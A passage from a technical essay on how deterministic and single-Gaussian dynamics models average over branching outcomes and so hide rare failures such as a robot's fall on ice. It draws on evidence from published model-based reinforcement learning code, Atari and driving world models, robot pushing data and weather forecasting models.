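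The best $\mu$ is the conditional mean $m$, as before. With $\mu=m$, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero gives $\sigma^2=\mathrm{Var}(Y)$. On the ice example, a well-trained network would therefore predict the correct mean, 1.231 m, and the correct standard deviation, 0.133 m.

However, the Gaussian has the wrong shape. The failure threshold is $(1.231-0.70)/0.133\approx4$ standard deviations below the mean, and a Gaussian gives a height that low a probability of only about 3 in 100,000. The true probability is 2 in 100, about 600 times as high. A planner that sampled heights from this Gaussian would need about 30,000 draws, on average, to get one fall.

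The Gaussian assigns only 6% probability to heights within 1 cm of standing, where the robot ends up in 98% of crossings, and 19% to heights more than 10 cm above standing, where it never ends up. The Gaussian is symmetric about the mean, but the real variance comes entirely from a few outcomes far below it.

The table gives the predictions for other values of $p$.

| True probability of a fall | Averaged height | Failure check on the average | Probability of a fall under the Gaussian |
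|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.241 m | No fall | 0.0000005% |
| 2% | 1.231 m | No fall | 0.003% |
| 5% | 1.203 m | No fall | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.155 m | No fall | 5.5% |
| 30% | 0.965 m | No fall | 27% |
| 50% | 0.775 m | No fall | 44% |
| 60% | 0.680 m | Fall | 52% |
| 90% | 0.395 m | Fall | 86% |

For common falls, the Gaussian is much better than the check alone, and it is nearly right when the probability of a fall is 30%. It fails for rare falls. Halving the probability from 2% to 1% makes the Gaussian's estimate about 6,000 times smaller, because the mean rises and the standard deviation shrinks.

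A planner could use the variance without assuming a Gaussian. Cantelli's inequality gives the largest probability that any distribution with a known mean and variance can have below a given point. For the ice, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(1.231-0.70)^2}\approx 0.059.$$

The predicted mean and variance are therefore compatible with any fall probability from zero to 5.9%. A cautious planner could assume the upper end. On the dry floor, where the standard deviation might be 1 cm, the same bound would be about 0.03%, so the planner could still tell the two routes apart. The variance does indicate that a fall is possible, but treating the prediction as Gaussian obscures this.

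In Huang's obstacle example, by contrast, a Gaussian exaggerates the danger. Suppose the robot passes with its center either 1 m to the left or 1 m to the right of the obstacle's center, with equal probability, and would collide if it came within 0.5 m. The matching Gaussian has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 m, which gives a 38% probability of a collision when the real probability is zero. Increasing the predicted variance would lower this figure but put more probability on wide detours that the robot never makes, and reducing the variance would raise it.

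Chua and colleagues acknowledge that a Gaussian is "reasonable if we assume that any stochasticity in the system is unimodal", and add that a network can output the parameters of other distributions. Huang proposes a mixture density network, which outputs a mixture of several weighted Gaussians instead of one point. On the ice, a mixture of two could put a weight of 0.98 on a narrow Gaussian at 1.25 m and 0.02 on another at 0.30 m. The failure check would then find falls in 2% of samples from this mixture. The mixture would also separate uncertainty about which branch occurs from the small variations within a branch, which a single variance adds together.

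Chua and colleagues also trained an ensemble of five networks, each on a different random resampling of the data. Differences between their predictions indicate where data is scarce, which is a separate problem from branching. Suppose an ensemble of deterministic networks is trained on data containing 50 crossings of the ice and one fall. The number of falls will vary between the resampled datasets, so the predicted heights will differ by a few centimetres, but none will be near 0.30 m. With unlimited data, even these differences would disappear, although the robot would fall just as often.

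### Failure checks in published code

Several published libraries for model-based reinforcement learning keep the failure check separate from the learned dynamics. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which trains a controller partly on short rollouts from a learned model. The instructions for its published code require anyone who adds an environment to supply a termination function, the rule that decides when a run ends.

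*MBRL-Lib* (Pineda, Amos and colleagues, 2021) describes a wrapper that turns a learned dynamics model into a simulated environment. The wrapper requires a termination function, which computes whether the run has ended after each simulated step. In the paper's example, the model is a Gaussian network for Hopper with 12 outputs, enough for the observation's 11 components and the reward, but not for a fall flag. The program imports a ready-made termination function for Hopper and passes it to the wrapper. The training data show whether each transition ended the run, so an engineer could train a fall flag on them, and Pineda and colleagues note that termination functions are often learned.

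Emote, a library from the game developer Embark Studios, has a similar wrapper. According to *module emote.models.model_env*, its termination function takes observations and returns either true or false, so it can't return a 2% chance for a single predicted state.

Whether this causes an error depends on what the model passes to the function. A deterministic model passes the averaged state, so the averaging happens before the check. A probabilistic model can pass random samples, and the share that fail the check estimates the probability of a fall. The wrapper of Pineda and colleagues lets the user choose whether to sample, and their Hopper example uses sampling. Sampling puts the check before the averaging, but it can't correct the shape of the predicted distribution. If the ice were part of Hopper, samples from a single Gaussian would still fail the height check only about 3 times in 100,000.

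Two MathWorks examples combine a deterministic model with a hand-written check for whether the run has ended. In *Train MBPO Agent to Balance Continuous Cart-Pole System*, a pole is hinged to a moving cart, and the run ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 m from its starting position. Three deterministic networks predict the next state. The program uses the true termination rule by default, but it can use a learned one instead. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Custom Training Loop* also uses three deterministic networks and the true rule.

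These examples use the same combination that hides the fall on the ice, but they don't show that it does harm there. MathWorks justifies the deterministic networks on the grounds that the cart-pole system is deterministic. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed, so there is no hidden variable to produce a second outcome. The rollouts are also at most two steps long. The trained controller in the first example scored 497.6 in a run of up to 500 steps, above the target of 470. The same code would hide rare falls if an engineer reused it for a system in which the same state can lead to different outcomes.

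A smooth penalty can replace the failure check. *Bidirectional Model-based Policy Optimization* lists a version of Hopper whose runs never end early and whose reward includes the term $-3(z-1.3)^2$, where $z$ is the torso height. At the averaged height of 1.231 m, the penalty is 0.014, about a fifth of the true average penalty of 0.067. Most of the true average comes from the 2% of crossings that end in a fall. Because the penalty is quadratic, the missing 0.053 is exactly three times the variance of the height. A model that also predicted the correct variance could add it back without knowing anything else about the shape of the distribution. The mean and variance are not enough to correct the failure check, because a distribution with no falls could have the same mean and variance.

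## Where has the averaging been observed?

The robot on the ice is a worked example, and the derivation assumed a network that had learned its task perfectly. Artificial tasks make it easiest to check how close trained networks come to that ideal, because the experimenter knows every possible outcome and its probability.

### Artificial tasks with known branches

Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017) ran an early test of this kind in *Learning Multimodal Transition Dynamics for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They invented a function with one input, $x$, and one output, $y$. Before noise is added, $y$ is 2.5 when $x$ is below −0.3. When $x$ is between −0.3 and 0.3, $y$ is $-4x$ with probability 0.8 and $4x$ with probability 0.2. When $x$ is above 0.3, $y$ is $0.2-x$ with probability 0.5, $5+\log(x+1)$ with probability 0.3, and $5x^2$ with probability 0.2. The noise is Gaussian, with a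 standard deviation of 0.1.

An ordinary network trained on 2,000 samples by squared error predicted the conditional mean. The formulas show that this mean can be far from any real outcome. At $x=0.25$ the branches are at 1 and −1, and the mean is −0.6, four standard deviations of the noise from the nearer branch. At $x=0.9$ the mean is 2.15, 19 standard deviations from the nearest branch. At $x=0.6$ the mean happens to equal the third branch, 1.80, so the averaged prediction is a real outcome there, although it occurs only 20% of the time.

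Moerland and colleagues plotted this network's predictions but gave no figure for how closely they followed the mean. They also tried giving a network random noise as an extra input, but its training did not converge. The networks that learned the branches were variational. During training, a second network receives the actual outcome and selects the random input to match it, so that each region of the noise comes to correspond to a particular branch. The variational networks also learned to ignore the noise where there was only one branch.

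The same paper includes a game on a 7-by-7 grid, in which the player moves predictably and two ghosts move at random. Moerland and colleagues report only variational networks for this game, so their results are evidence that a network can learn the separate possible outcomes, but they don't test averaging. If the positions were plain numbers, a network trained to minimize squared error would predict each ghost's average next position. In an open part of the grid, one of the ghosts is equally likely to move in each direction, so its average next position is the square it already occupies. That prediction would be wrong because this ghost always moves, but a check for impossible states wouldn't catch it, since a ghost can stand on that square.

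Huang measured the averaging in a more recent test. The input is a pair of numbers, $X_1$ and $X_2$, drawn at random between −1 and 1, and the next state is another pair. Its first number is always close to $X_1+0.2$, and its second is close to either $0.35X_2+1.25$ or $0.35X_2-1.25$. These two branches are 2.5 apart, and the noise around each has a standard deviation of 0.12. The input affects the probability of each branch but doesn't determine which occurs.

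Huang trained a deterministic network by squared error, a network that predicted a single Gaussian, and a mixture density network with two Gaussians. Each had 6,000 training examples, and Huang repeated the experiment with five random seeds. The single-Gaussian network had slightly more parameters than the mixture network (10,597 against 10,570), so the mixture network had no advantage in size.

The measure of success was energy distance, which compares two distributions and is zero only when they are the same. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the prediction and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the true outcomes, it is

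$$2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|.$$

The deterministic network had an energy distance of 0.869, the single Gaussian 0.191 and the mixture 0.002. The mixture's estimates of the branch probabilities were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average.

Huang describes the deterministic network as close to the conditional mean. By the task's formulas, a prediction exactly at the conditional mean would have an energy distance of about 0.864. The measured value was 0.869, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.013, so the network behaved almost exactly as expected from the derivation.

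However, not all of the 0.869 comes from averaging separate branches. A single predicted point has no spread, so the energy distance would be about 0.09 even if there were only one branch and the network predicted its center perfectly.

### When the branches overlap or one is rare

The mixture's advantage depends on how far apart the branches are. Huang varied this distance for the two probabilistic models, with the following results.

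| Distance between branch centers | In standard deviations of the noise | Energy distance, one Gaussian | Energy distance, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.0007 | 0.0008 |
| 0.20 | 1.7 | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |
| 0.50 | 4.2 | 0.0069 | 0.0011 |
| 1.00 | 8.3 | 0.0391 | 0.0010 |
| 2.00 | 16.7 | 0.1379 | 0.0012 |
| 2.50 | 20.8 | 0.1913 | 0.0022 |

In the first two rows, the single Gaussian matches or slightly outperforms the mixture. Two equally likely bell curves merge into a single peak when their centers are no more than two standard deviations apart, so at these distances there are no separate branches to represent. The average of the two centers is a common outcome, and predicting it does little harm.

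Huang's appendix also includes a test with unequal branch probabilities, which is closer to the case of a rare fall. As one branch became more likely, the single Gaussian's energy distance dropped from 0.191 to between 0.154 and 0.161, while the mixture's stayed near 0.002. But even in the most unequal setting, the rarer branch has a probability of 12% at the center of the input range and about one in six on average, both well above the 2% chance of a fall. Its probability drops to about 1% only in one corner of the range, and the published figures average over all inputs. The test also leaves out the deterministic network.

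Energy distance is a poor measure of how well a model predicts rare falls. On the ice, the averaged prediction of 1.231 m has an energy distance of 0.037 m from the true outcomes. A model that always predicts standing has an energy distance of 0.0008 m, about 49 times smaller, even though it never predicts a fall. A low energy distance can therefore mean either that a model has the right distribution or that it misses a rare outcome.

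### Blurred players and vanishing ghosts

Averaging blurs images. If a game character is equally likely to go left or right, the average image shows a half-transparent copy of it in each position.

Moerland and colleagues describe an example from Ms. Pacman in a footnote. In 2015, Oh and colleagues trained a network to predict frames of Atari games by squared error, and it worked well for games whose next frame was predictable. The ghosts in Ms. Pacman choose their direction at random when they reach a junction, and in the predicted video they blurred away there within a few frames.

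This is a description of one video, with no measurements. Averaging explains the disappearances better than the ghosts' small size does, because the ghosts disappeared at junctions, where their next move is uncertain. A ghost covers few pixels, so it contributes little to the squared error of the whole image, and a network might lose it for that reason alone, but then ghosts should fade in straight corridors too.

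*Diffusion for World Modeling* (Alonso et al., 2024) gives a better-controlled example with DIAMOND, a model that predicts Atari frames by diffusion. A diffusion model starts from random noise and turns it into an image in one or more steps. At each step, the best prediction is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. The starting noise contains almost no information about the next frame, so a single step gives an image close to the average of all possible next frames. With several steps, the partly cleaned image starts to resemble one outcome more than the others, and each later step averages over a narrower set of images.

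In the game Boxing, a white player fights a black player. The model received the white player's actions as input but not the black player's. With a single step, the model drew the white player in the correct place but drew the black player as a blur between several possible positions. With several steps, both players were sharp.

The white player acts as a control. Taking too few steps could produce a poor image for reasons unrelated to averaging, but the same trained network generated both players in the same frame, and only the player whose next move was uncertain became blurred. In Breakout, whose transitions are deterministic, a single step was accurate enough throughout. The Boxing example is more convincing evidence of averaging than the ghosts, although it too is a picture chosen to illustrate the point, and *Diffusion for World Modeling* does not report how often the blur occurs.

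### Does the same push give separate outcomes?

In games, a random number generator or an unseen opponent makes several outcomes possible. For physical robots, the best evidence comes from repeating the same action many times. In 2016, Yu, Bauza and colleagues published a large dataset of a robot arm pushing steel objects across a table. It includes 2,000 identical pushes on each of four surfaces (plywood, polyurethane, and the hard plastics ABS and Delrin). Each push moved the object 150 mm at 20 mm per second, and the robot then dragged it back roughly to the middle of the table.

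Ma and Rodriguez (2018) reanalyzed these pushes in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*. They plotted all the paths relative to the object's starting position, as a typical dynamics model would represent them. The paths did not form a single bell-shaped spread, and on some surfaces they split into separate groups.

Most of this apparent randomness came from the object's starting angle on the table, which differed from push to push. The usual representation leaves that angle out because it assumes that friction is the same in every direction, but on these surfaces friction varied with direction. Plywood, for example, has fibers that run one way. After adding the starting angle, Ma and Rodriguez found that the outcome was nearly deterministic.

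The standard deviation of the outcomes is the lowest root-mean-square error that any single prediction for this push could reach without the starting angle. For rotation on polyurethane, it was 4.53 degrees. A curve that used the angle reduced the error to 1.14 degrees, removing 94% of the squared error. On plywood the error fell from 4.74 to 2.07 degrees. On ABS it fell only from 3.21 to 2.99 degrees, and on Delrin it stayed at 1.28 degrees, although the angle improved predictions of the object's final position. Ma and Rodriguez attribute the remaining spread on ABS and Delrin to wear, since the robot had pushed the object over the same patch hundreds of times.

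The way the robot collected the data also helped create the separate groups. Dragging the object back tended to turn it towards particular angles, so most pushes on plywood started at around 100 degrees. Ma and Rodriguez reproduced this in a simulation of plywood, where the object settled into a stable direction in fewer than 50 cycles whatever its initial angle. If the robot had placed the object at evenly spread angles, the outcomes might have formed a continuous range. A deterministic model trained on the robot's data without the angle as an input would learn an average that depends partly on how the robot reset the object.

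Bauza and Rodriguez collected a second dataset with the same equipment for *A Probabilistic Data-Driven Model for Planar Pushing* (2017). They chose 11 contact points on the object and 31 pushing angles, and repeated each 1 cm push 100 times. The repeats were identical to within the precision of the sensors and motors. Some pushes led to nearly the same outcome every time, some to widely scattered outcomes, and some to outcomes that fell into separate groups. Whether outcomes branch can therefore depend on the state and action, even with one robot and one object.

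Both studies show that robot data can contain branches, but neither shows a network averaging them, because neither trained a deterministic network by squared error. Bauza and Rodriguez used Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a mean and a variance for each push. Their model would describe two groups of outcomes with one ellipse, much as a single Gaussian does on the ice. They also compared it with a simpler version that assumed the same amount of noise for every push. The first model described the spread of outcomes much better, but the two had almost the same squared error, so this is another case where comparing squared errors does not reveal the difference between such models.

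### Does predicting learned features avoid the problem?

Some researchers hope that predicting learned features will reduce the averaging, because an encoder doesn't have to keep everything in an image. For example, the exact pattern of glare on the ice is unpredictable and doesn't affect the robot. If the encoder drops it, the predictor has no glare to average. Huang describes this as an attraction of models that predict features, which can use their capacity for what is predictable and ignore irrelevant pixel detail.

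A fall is also unpredictable, but it matters. If the encoder gives a standing robot and a fallen one the same features, the predictor has nothing to average, but the planner can't detect a fall. If the features differ, a predictor trained with squared error again predicts something between the two. Song and colleagues therefore attribute the problem to the predictor's single output, not to the encoder.

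Training the encoder and the predictor together can make the encoder more likely to drop unpredictable events, because dropping them reduces the prediction error whether or not they are important. Some other part of the training then has to preserve the important ones, such as learning to predict reward or value, which a later section discusses. A frozen encoder can't adapt to the predictor, so any uncertainty in its features remains.

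Porcher and colleagues tested prediction with a frozen encoder, DINOv3, which converts images into general-purpose features. In their artificial task, a red square and a blue ball move around a box. Whenever one hits a wall, it either bounces normally or goes back the way it came, each with probability 0.5. After watching 16 frames, a model predicts the features of the next 16, and a separate decoder converts these into positions. Porcher and colleagues could list every possible future, so they could measure the precision error, which is the distance from each predicted path to the nearest possible one.

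Averaging the ball's positions after a normal bounce and after a reversal would produce a ball that leaves the wall at a right angle and travels more slowly than the real one. The ball moves away from the wall in both cases, but a normal bounce preserves its direction along the wall and a reversal flips it, so the movements along the wall cancel out. Averaged features need not decode to this path, because the decoder is not linear.

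The precision error was 15.7 for a deterministic predictor and 4.35 for FlowWM, which had the same architecture but sampled its predictions. DINO-WM, an existing deterministic model that predicts one frame at a time, had an error of 16.1. Decoding the true future features gave an error of 1.01, which is the part due to the decoder. The deterministic predictions were therefore far from any possible future, as expected from averaging.

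But Porcher and colleagues also rebuilt an earlier model by Walker and colleagues, which samples its predictions as FlowWM does, and its error was 14.5. Sampling alone was not enough for a low error, and a model that doesn't average can be almost as far from every possible future as one that does. Porcher and colleagues think standard designs work poorly with so many features. Averaging is still the most natural explanation for the deterministic model's error, since any single prediction has to leave out most of the futures, but the precision error alone isn't enough to prove it.

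Porcher and colleagues then tested the models on Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Each model received four frames and predicted the next 12, or 1.2 seconds. They ran an object detector on the predicted features to find large vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and scored the results by average precision, for which higher is better. The deterministic predictor scored 15.2 and FlowWM 20.9.

The scoring favors models that sample. FlowWM made three predictions and was scored on the best one, and picking the best one requires knowing what really happened. A deterministic model makes the same prediction every time, so extra attempts can't help it. With six attempts, FlowWM's score rose by 0.8 points to 21.7. If every doubling of attempts adds the same amount, a single attempt would have scored about 19.6, still well above 15.2. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the first few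 extra attempts usually help the most.

Porcher and colleagues also made a comparison that doesn't depend on picking the best attempt. They converted the predicted features back into video and used a standard measure of how closely a collection of generated videos resembles real ones. FlowWM scored 87.3 and the deterministic predictor scored 152.4, where lower is better. This agrees with the claim that the deterministic predictions are blurred, although anything unrealistic in a video can worsen the score. The detector scored 65.1 on the true future features and far lower on both models' predictions, so averaging can account for only part of the task's difficulty.

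### A single prediction for each car

Song and colleagues tested their model, Branch-JEPA, on Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded traffic. The model receives five seconds of a road user's movement, along with nearby traffic and a map, and predicts the next six seconds. It makes six predictions in latent space, each with a probability, and decodes them separately into paths. For comparison, Song and colleagues trained a model with one output, widened to almost exactly the same number of parameters. They evaluated both on 24,988 scenes and repeated the training with five seeds.

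The comparison used the energy score, which adapts energy distance to cases where only one real outcome is known for each prediction. The score is the average distance from the predicted paths to the real one, minus half the average distance between the predicted paths. Lower is better, and a model with the right probabilities gets the best score on average. The single-output model scored 2.84 and Branch-JEPA scored 2.08. A third model, which made one prediction in latent space and split it into six paths only at the end, scored 2.11. Having several outputs therefore accounts for about 95% of the improvement, and placing the branches in latent space accounts for the rest.

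Song and colleagues also trained their single-output model on the energy score, which for one output is the unsquared distance to the real path. As with absolute error, the best prediction is a kind of median, not the mean. The experiment is good evidence that one prediction leaves out a lot of what can happen on a road, but it doesn't measure regression to the mean.

The single output did better in some respects. In a separate experiment, where all models shared the same frozen decoder, its predicted endpoint was about 5.7 m from the real one, compared with 6.3 m for Branch-JEPA's most likely path. Branch-JEPA's result is similar to that of the truthful sampler on the ice, which had a higher squared error than the averaging model. The single prediction also stayed on drivable ground slightly more often, with about 98.2% of its paths doing so, compared with 96.8% of Branch-JEPA's when weighted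 by probability.

So these single predictions rarely sent a car off the road. One reason may be the unsquared distance used in training, and another is that the test is lenient. At a junction, the average of turning left and going straight on is a diagonal path across drivable ground, so it passes the test even though no driver would take it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't cover lanes, collisions or how cars can move.

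### How to recognize averaging in a trained model

To check for averaging, an engineer can start by repeating one transition many times from the same recorded state and looking at the outcomes, as Bauza and Rodriguez did. Held-out squared error can't replace this test, because predicting the conditional mean gives the lowest possible squared error.

In a simulator, the engineer should restore only the variables that the model receives and let everything else vary. Restoring the simulator's complete state, including its random number generator, would produce the same outcome every time and hide the other possible outcomes. On a real robot, if a hidden variable happens to stay fixed during the repetitions, as the starting angle did for long stretches of pushes on ABS, the outcomes will look more predictable than they are in general.

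Observing rare branches also takes many repetitions. As calculated earlier, a fall with a 2% probability has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 149 repetitions, and rarer branches need proportionally more. Where repetition is impractical, an engineer can group recorded transitions from similar states, but differences between those states will then cause some of the spread.

The next step is to plot the residuals, which are the actual outcomes minus the predictions. A model with small, ordinary errors has residuals clustered around zero. On the ice, an averaging model has 98% of its residuals at +1.9 cm, 2% at −93.1 cm and none at zero, though they average zero. If standing and falling were equally likely, the plot would have an obvious gap around zero. Because falls are rare, the main cluster is so close to zero that sensor noise could hide the shift. The few residuals far below zero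 are easier to see, but a model that ignores the fall would have them too.

Plotting all the residuals from a large dataset together can hide the pattern, because residuals from states with one outcome fill the gap around zero. It is better to plot the residuals separately for each repeated state or group of similar states.

The third test is Porcher and colleagues' precision error, the distance from the prediction to the nearest real outcome. Real outcomes also differ slightly from one another, so the engineer needs a baseline, which can be the distance from each real outcome to the nearest other one. The prediction should be no farther away than that. Porcher and colleagues also measured the distance from each possible future to the nearest prediction, which shows whether the predictions miss any futures. The table gives both distances and the energy distance for three models of the icy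 patch.

| Model | Predicted height | From the prediction to the nearest real outcome | From the fallen height to the nearest prediction | Energy distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages the outcomes | 1.231 m | 1.9 cm | 93.1 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Ignores the fall | 1.250 m | 0 cm | 95.0 cm | 0.08 cm |
| Samples with the right probabilities | 1.250 m or 0.300 m | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |

The fourth column identifies the two models that can't predict a fall, but it hardly distinguishes between them. The third column separates averaging from ignoring the fall by only 1.9 cm, and a network with an ordinary error of 2 cm would look the same. The distance can also be zero by coincidence, as it was at $x=0.6$ in Moerland and colleagues' function.

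Changing the training data gives a clearer answer. If an engineer includes every fall ten times and retrains the network, an averaging model's prediction on the ice should drop from 1.231 m to 1.09 m, as calculated earlier. A network with a constant 2 cm error would not be expected to change its prediction that much. The size of the drop also shows whether the prediction depends on the frequency of falls as strongly as the derivation implies. The test requires training a second network, which is unsuitable for planning because its training data deliberately overstates how often falls happen.

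Once an engineer knows that a model is averaging, they can look for a missing variable by adding candidate measurements to the input and retraining. If the error falls sharply, as it did on polyurethane when Ma and Rodriguez added the starting angle, the new measurement largely determines which branch occurs, and a deterministic model may be adequate. If no available measurement helps, the model must be able to represent more than one outcome.

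## What happens when averaged predictions are fed back over many steps?

In a rollout, the model predicts the first step from a real state and each later step from its own previous output. On the ice, that output is an averaged state, 1.231 m.

A perfectly trained network has learned a function $g$ that gives the average next height for every height in its training data. After two steps, the robot's true mean height is the average of $g$ over the heights it could have after one step. The rollout averages those heights first and then applies $g$:

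$$\text{true mean: }\mathbb{E}[g(h_1)],\qquad\text{rollout: }g(\mathbb{E}[h_1]).$$

The two are equal if $g$ is a straight line through all the possible outcomes. Otherwise they usually differ, just as the failure check on the average height differs from the average of the failure check. On the ice, the true mean after two steps is $0.98\times1.231+0.02\times0.30=1.212$ m. The rollout gives $g(1.231)$, which the training data may not determine.

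If every recorded robot was at 1.25 m or 0.30 m, the network could output anything for 1.231 m without changing its training loss. If some recorded robots crouched to 1.231 m, the network has learned what a crouching robot does next, not what follows from a 2% chance of lying on the floor. In Huang's obstacle example, the training data cannot contain a transition from the averaged position, because that position is inside the obstacle.

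### Fifty steps on the ice

Suppose the ice is long enough for 50 steps and a robot that falls stays down. The chance of still standing after $t$ steps is $0.98^t$, so the mean height is $0.30+0.95\times0.98^t$ metres. After 50 steps, the robot has fallen in 64% of runs and the mean height is 0.65 m.

Two networks can fit the training data equally well and still give very different rollouts. Both predict 1.231 m for a standing robot and 0.30 m for a fallen one. The "flat" network gives the same output for an input of 1.231 m as for a standing robot, so it predicts 1.231 m at every later step. The risk of falling lowers its predicted height by 1.9 cm at the first step and never lowers it further. The "linear" network interpolates between its two training points, so its $g$ is a straight line and its rollout reproduces the true mean exactly.

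| Step | Runs in which the robot has fallen | Flat network | Linear network (equal to the true mean) | Failure check on the linear network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.231 m | 1.231 m | No fall |
| 10 | 18% | 1.231 m | 1.076 m | No fall |
| 25 | 40% | 1.231 m | 0.873 m | No fall |
| 42 | 57% | 1.231 m | 0.707 m | No fall |
| 43 | 58% | 1.231 m | 0.699 m | Fall |
| 50 | 64% | 1.231 m | 0.646 m | Fall |

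The flat network's predictions imply that fifty steps on the ice are as safe as one. The linear network's predictions imply that the robot is safe for 42 steps and certain to have fallen at step 43, when 42% of real robots are still standing. No real run matches either prediction. A real robot stays at 1.25 m until it falls, which could happen at any step, and then stays at 0.30 m.

Other networks can lie between the two. Let $k$ be the share of a dip below standing height that the network carries over to the next step. Each predicted dip is then 1.9 cm plus $k$ times the previous one, and the dips level off at $1.9/(1-k)$ cm. The flat network has $k=0$ and the linear one $k=0.98$. With $k=0.5$ the dip levels off at 3.8 cm, and with $k=0.9$ at 19 cm. The failure check returns "fall" only if $k$ is above about 0.965. If real robots straighten up within a step of crouching, the network will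 learn a small $k$ from the data near standing height, so I expect an engineer's network to behave more like the flat one.

The error can also go the other way. Nagabandi and colleagues trained their network to predict changes in state. Such a network might learn the same change, −1.9 cm, for every height near standing. Its predicted robot would then sink at each step and reach the failure threshold at step 29, by which point 44% of real robots have fallen.

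In tasks like Hopper, where a fall ends the run, the data contain no transitions that start from a fallen robot, so the network's predictions for low heights are extrapolation.

A model that samples its predictions avoids these problems. It feeds back either 1.25 m or 0.30 m, so every input is a state that can occur, and 64% of its 50-step rollouts end in a fall. Adding a fall flag can also correct the flat network's predictions. If the flag's predicted probability of a fall is 2% at each step, multiplying the chances of staying up over 50 steps gives the correct 36%.

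### Training on several steps at once

The discussion above is about models trained on single transitions. An engineer can instead start from a recorded state, run the model for several steps with the recorded actions, compare each predicted state with the corresponding recorded state, and adjust the weights to reduce the total error. Kulkarni and colleagues did this over 200 steps.

The derivation for squared error now applies to each step of the rollout. The best prediction for step 50 is the mean of the real states 50 steps after the start, 0.65 m, whatever the network predicted in between. This gives a much stronger training signal than a single step. At step 50, the flat network has an expected squared error of 0.551 m², against 0.209 m² for the true mean, so representing the falls removes 62% of the error, compared with 2% on a single step.

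Multi-step training also gives the model its own averaged predictions as inputs, so the loss now constrains how the model responds to them. To get the second step right, the network has to turn 1.231 m into 1.212 m. That conflicts with the data if real robots crouch to 1.231 m and then stand up again, unless some other part of the state distinguishes the two cases. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) suggests that weather models may face a related conflict, because multi-step training requires each forecast to be both accurate and a good starting point for the next one.

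Multi-step training constrains the network's response only to inputs that occur in the training rollouts. A network trained on 12 steps of the ice would receive its own outputs down to about 1.06 m, and its response to heights between 1.06 m and 0.30 m would again be undetermined. Within the 12 steps, it still learns an average. Perfect multi-step training leads to the linear network's column in the table, where the prediction switches suddenly from "no fall" to "fall".

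### Why weather models blur

The largest body of evidence on long rollouts comes from weather forecasting. A learned weather model is a dynamics model without actions. It predicts the next state of the atmosphere from the recent state, then uses that prediction as input for the next step. Small errors in measuring the atmosphere grow into a wide range of possible futures. These futures usually form a continuous spread rather than two separate branches, so the evidence is more about averaging in general than about rare falls.

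GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, is the best-studied example. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) trained it by squared error on 39 years of reconstructed past weather. It takes two states six hours apart, each with 227 variables at about a million points on the globe, and predicts the state six hours later. During training, they raised the number of steps in the loss from one to 12, or three days. GraphCast had lower error than HRES, the high-resolution physics forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). But its forecasts were blurred, increasingly so at longer lead times.

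Meteorologists call the reason the double penalty. Suppose a forecast contains a storm of the right strength in the wrong place. Squared error penalizes it once where the storm was and again where the storm wasn't, while a forecast with no storm pays only once. (This is the same factor of two that made the truthful sampler look bad on the ice.)

Subich and colleagues work this out for a forecast that is partly right. Let the real variations have a typical size of 1, let the forecast variations have size $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between them. The expected squared error is

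$$\sigma^2+1-2\rho\sigma,$$

which is smallest at $\sigma=\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, a full-strength forecast has an error of 1, exactly the same as a blank map. A half-strength forecast has an error of 0.75.

The same formula applies separately to weather patterns of each size. Forecasts of small patterns lose their correlation with reality sooner than forecasts of large ones, so training with squared error weakens the small patterns first. Subich and colleagues checked this on a coarser version of GraphCast during its training. For temperature patterns about 400 km across, the strength of the forecast variations closely followed their correlation with the real ones. When training was extended to 12 steps, smoothing increased at longer lead times.

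### How much the training horizon matters

Lam and colleagues tested the link between blur and training horizon by training versions of GraphCast on different numbers of steps, then fitting the blurring filter that most reduced each version's squared error. Extra blurring generally helped only at lead times beyond a version's training horizon, so each version had learned roughly the right amount of blur up to that horizon but not beyond it. Versions trained on fewer steps tended to be more accurate at short lead times and less accurate at long ones.

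In *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with another network, trained on 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 or 11 steps. They measured the differences between nine forecasts for the same moment, started 12 hours apart. Training on more steps substantially reduced both the error of a single forecast and the differences between forecasts. The accuracy of the nine forecasts' average improved much less, so multi-step training had mostly the same effect as averaging the forecasts.

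Smoothness also has causes other than the loss. In the same experiments, a network with a coarser internal grid also produced forecasts that differed less from one another.

Brenowitz and colleagues claim that any model with better single forecasts at long lead times gets them by artificially reducing variance. I think that is too strong. Lam and colleagues fitted blurring filters to both HRES and GraphCast, so that both could benefit from smoothing, and GraphCast still did better on 88% of the combinations. However, their filters were the same everywhere, and a filter that adapted to local conditions might have helped HRES more.

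*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that smoothing can keep long rollouts stable, though it weakens extremes and reduces small-scale detail. An engineer who removes the averaging from the robot's model may likewise find that its rollouts become less stable.

### What changed when the loss changed

Subich and colleagues measured how much detail GraphCast loses. On a grid with points about 28 km apart, its five-day forecasts had already lost a quarter of the energy in patterns 1,250 km across, and more in smaller ones. They then continued training the published model with a modified loss. For patterns of one size, squared error can be split into two parts:

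$$(\sigma-1)^2+2\sigma(1-\rho).$$

The second part rewards a weak forecast, because shrinking $\sigma$ reduces the penalty for poor correlation. Replacing the $\sigma$ in front of the bracket with the larger of $\sigma^2$ and 1 removes that reward, and the best $\sigma$ is then 1, whatever the correlation.

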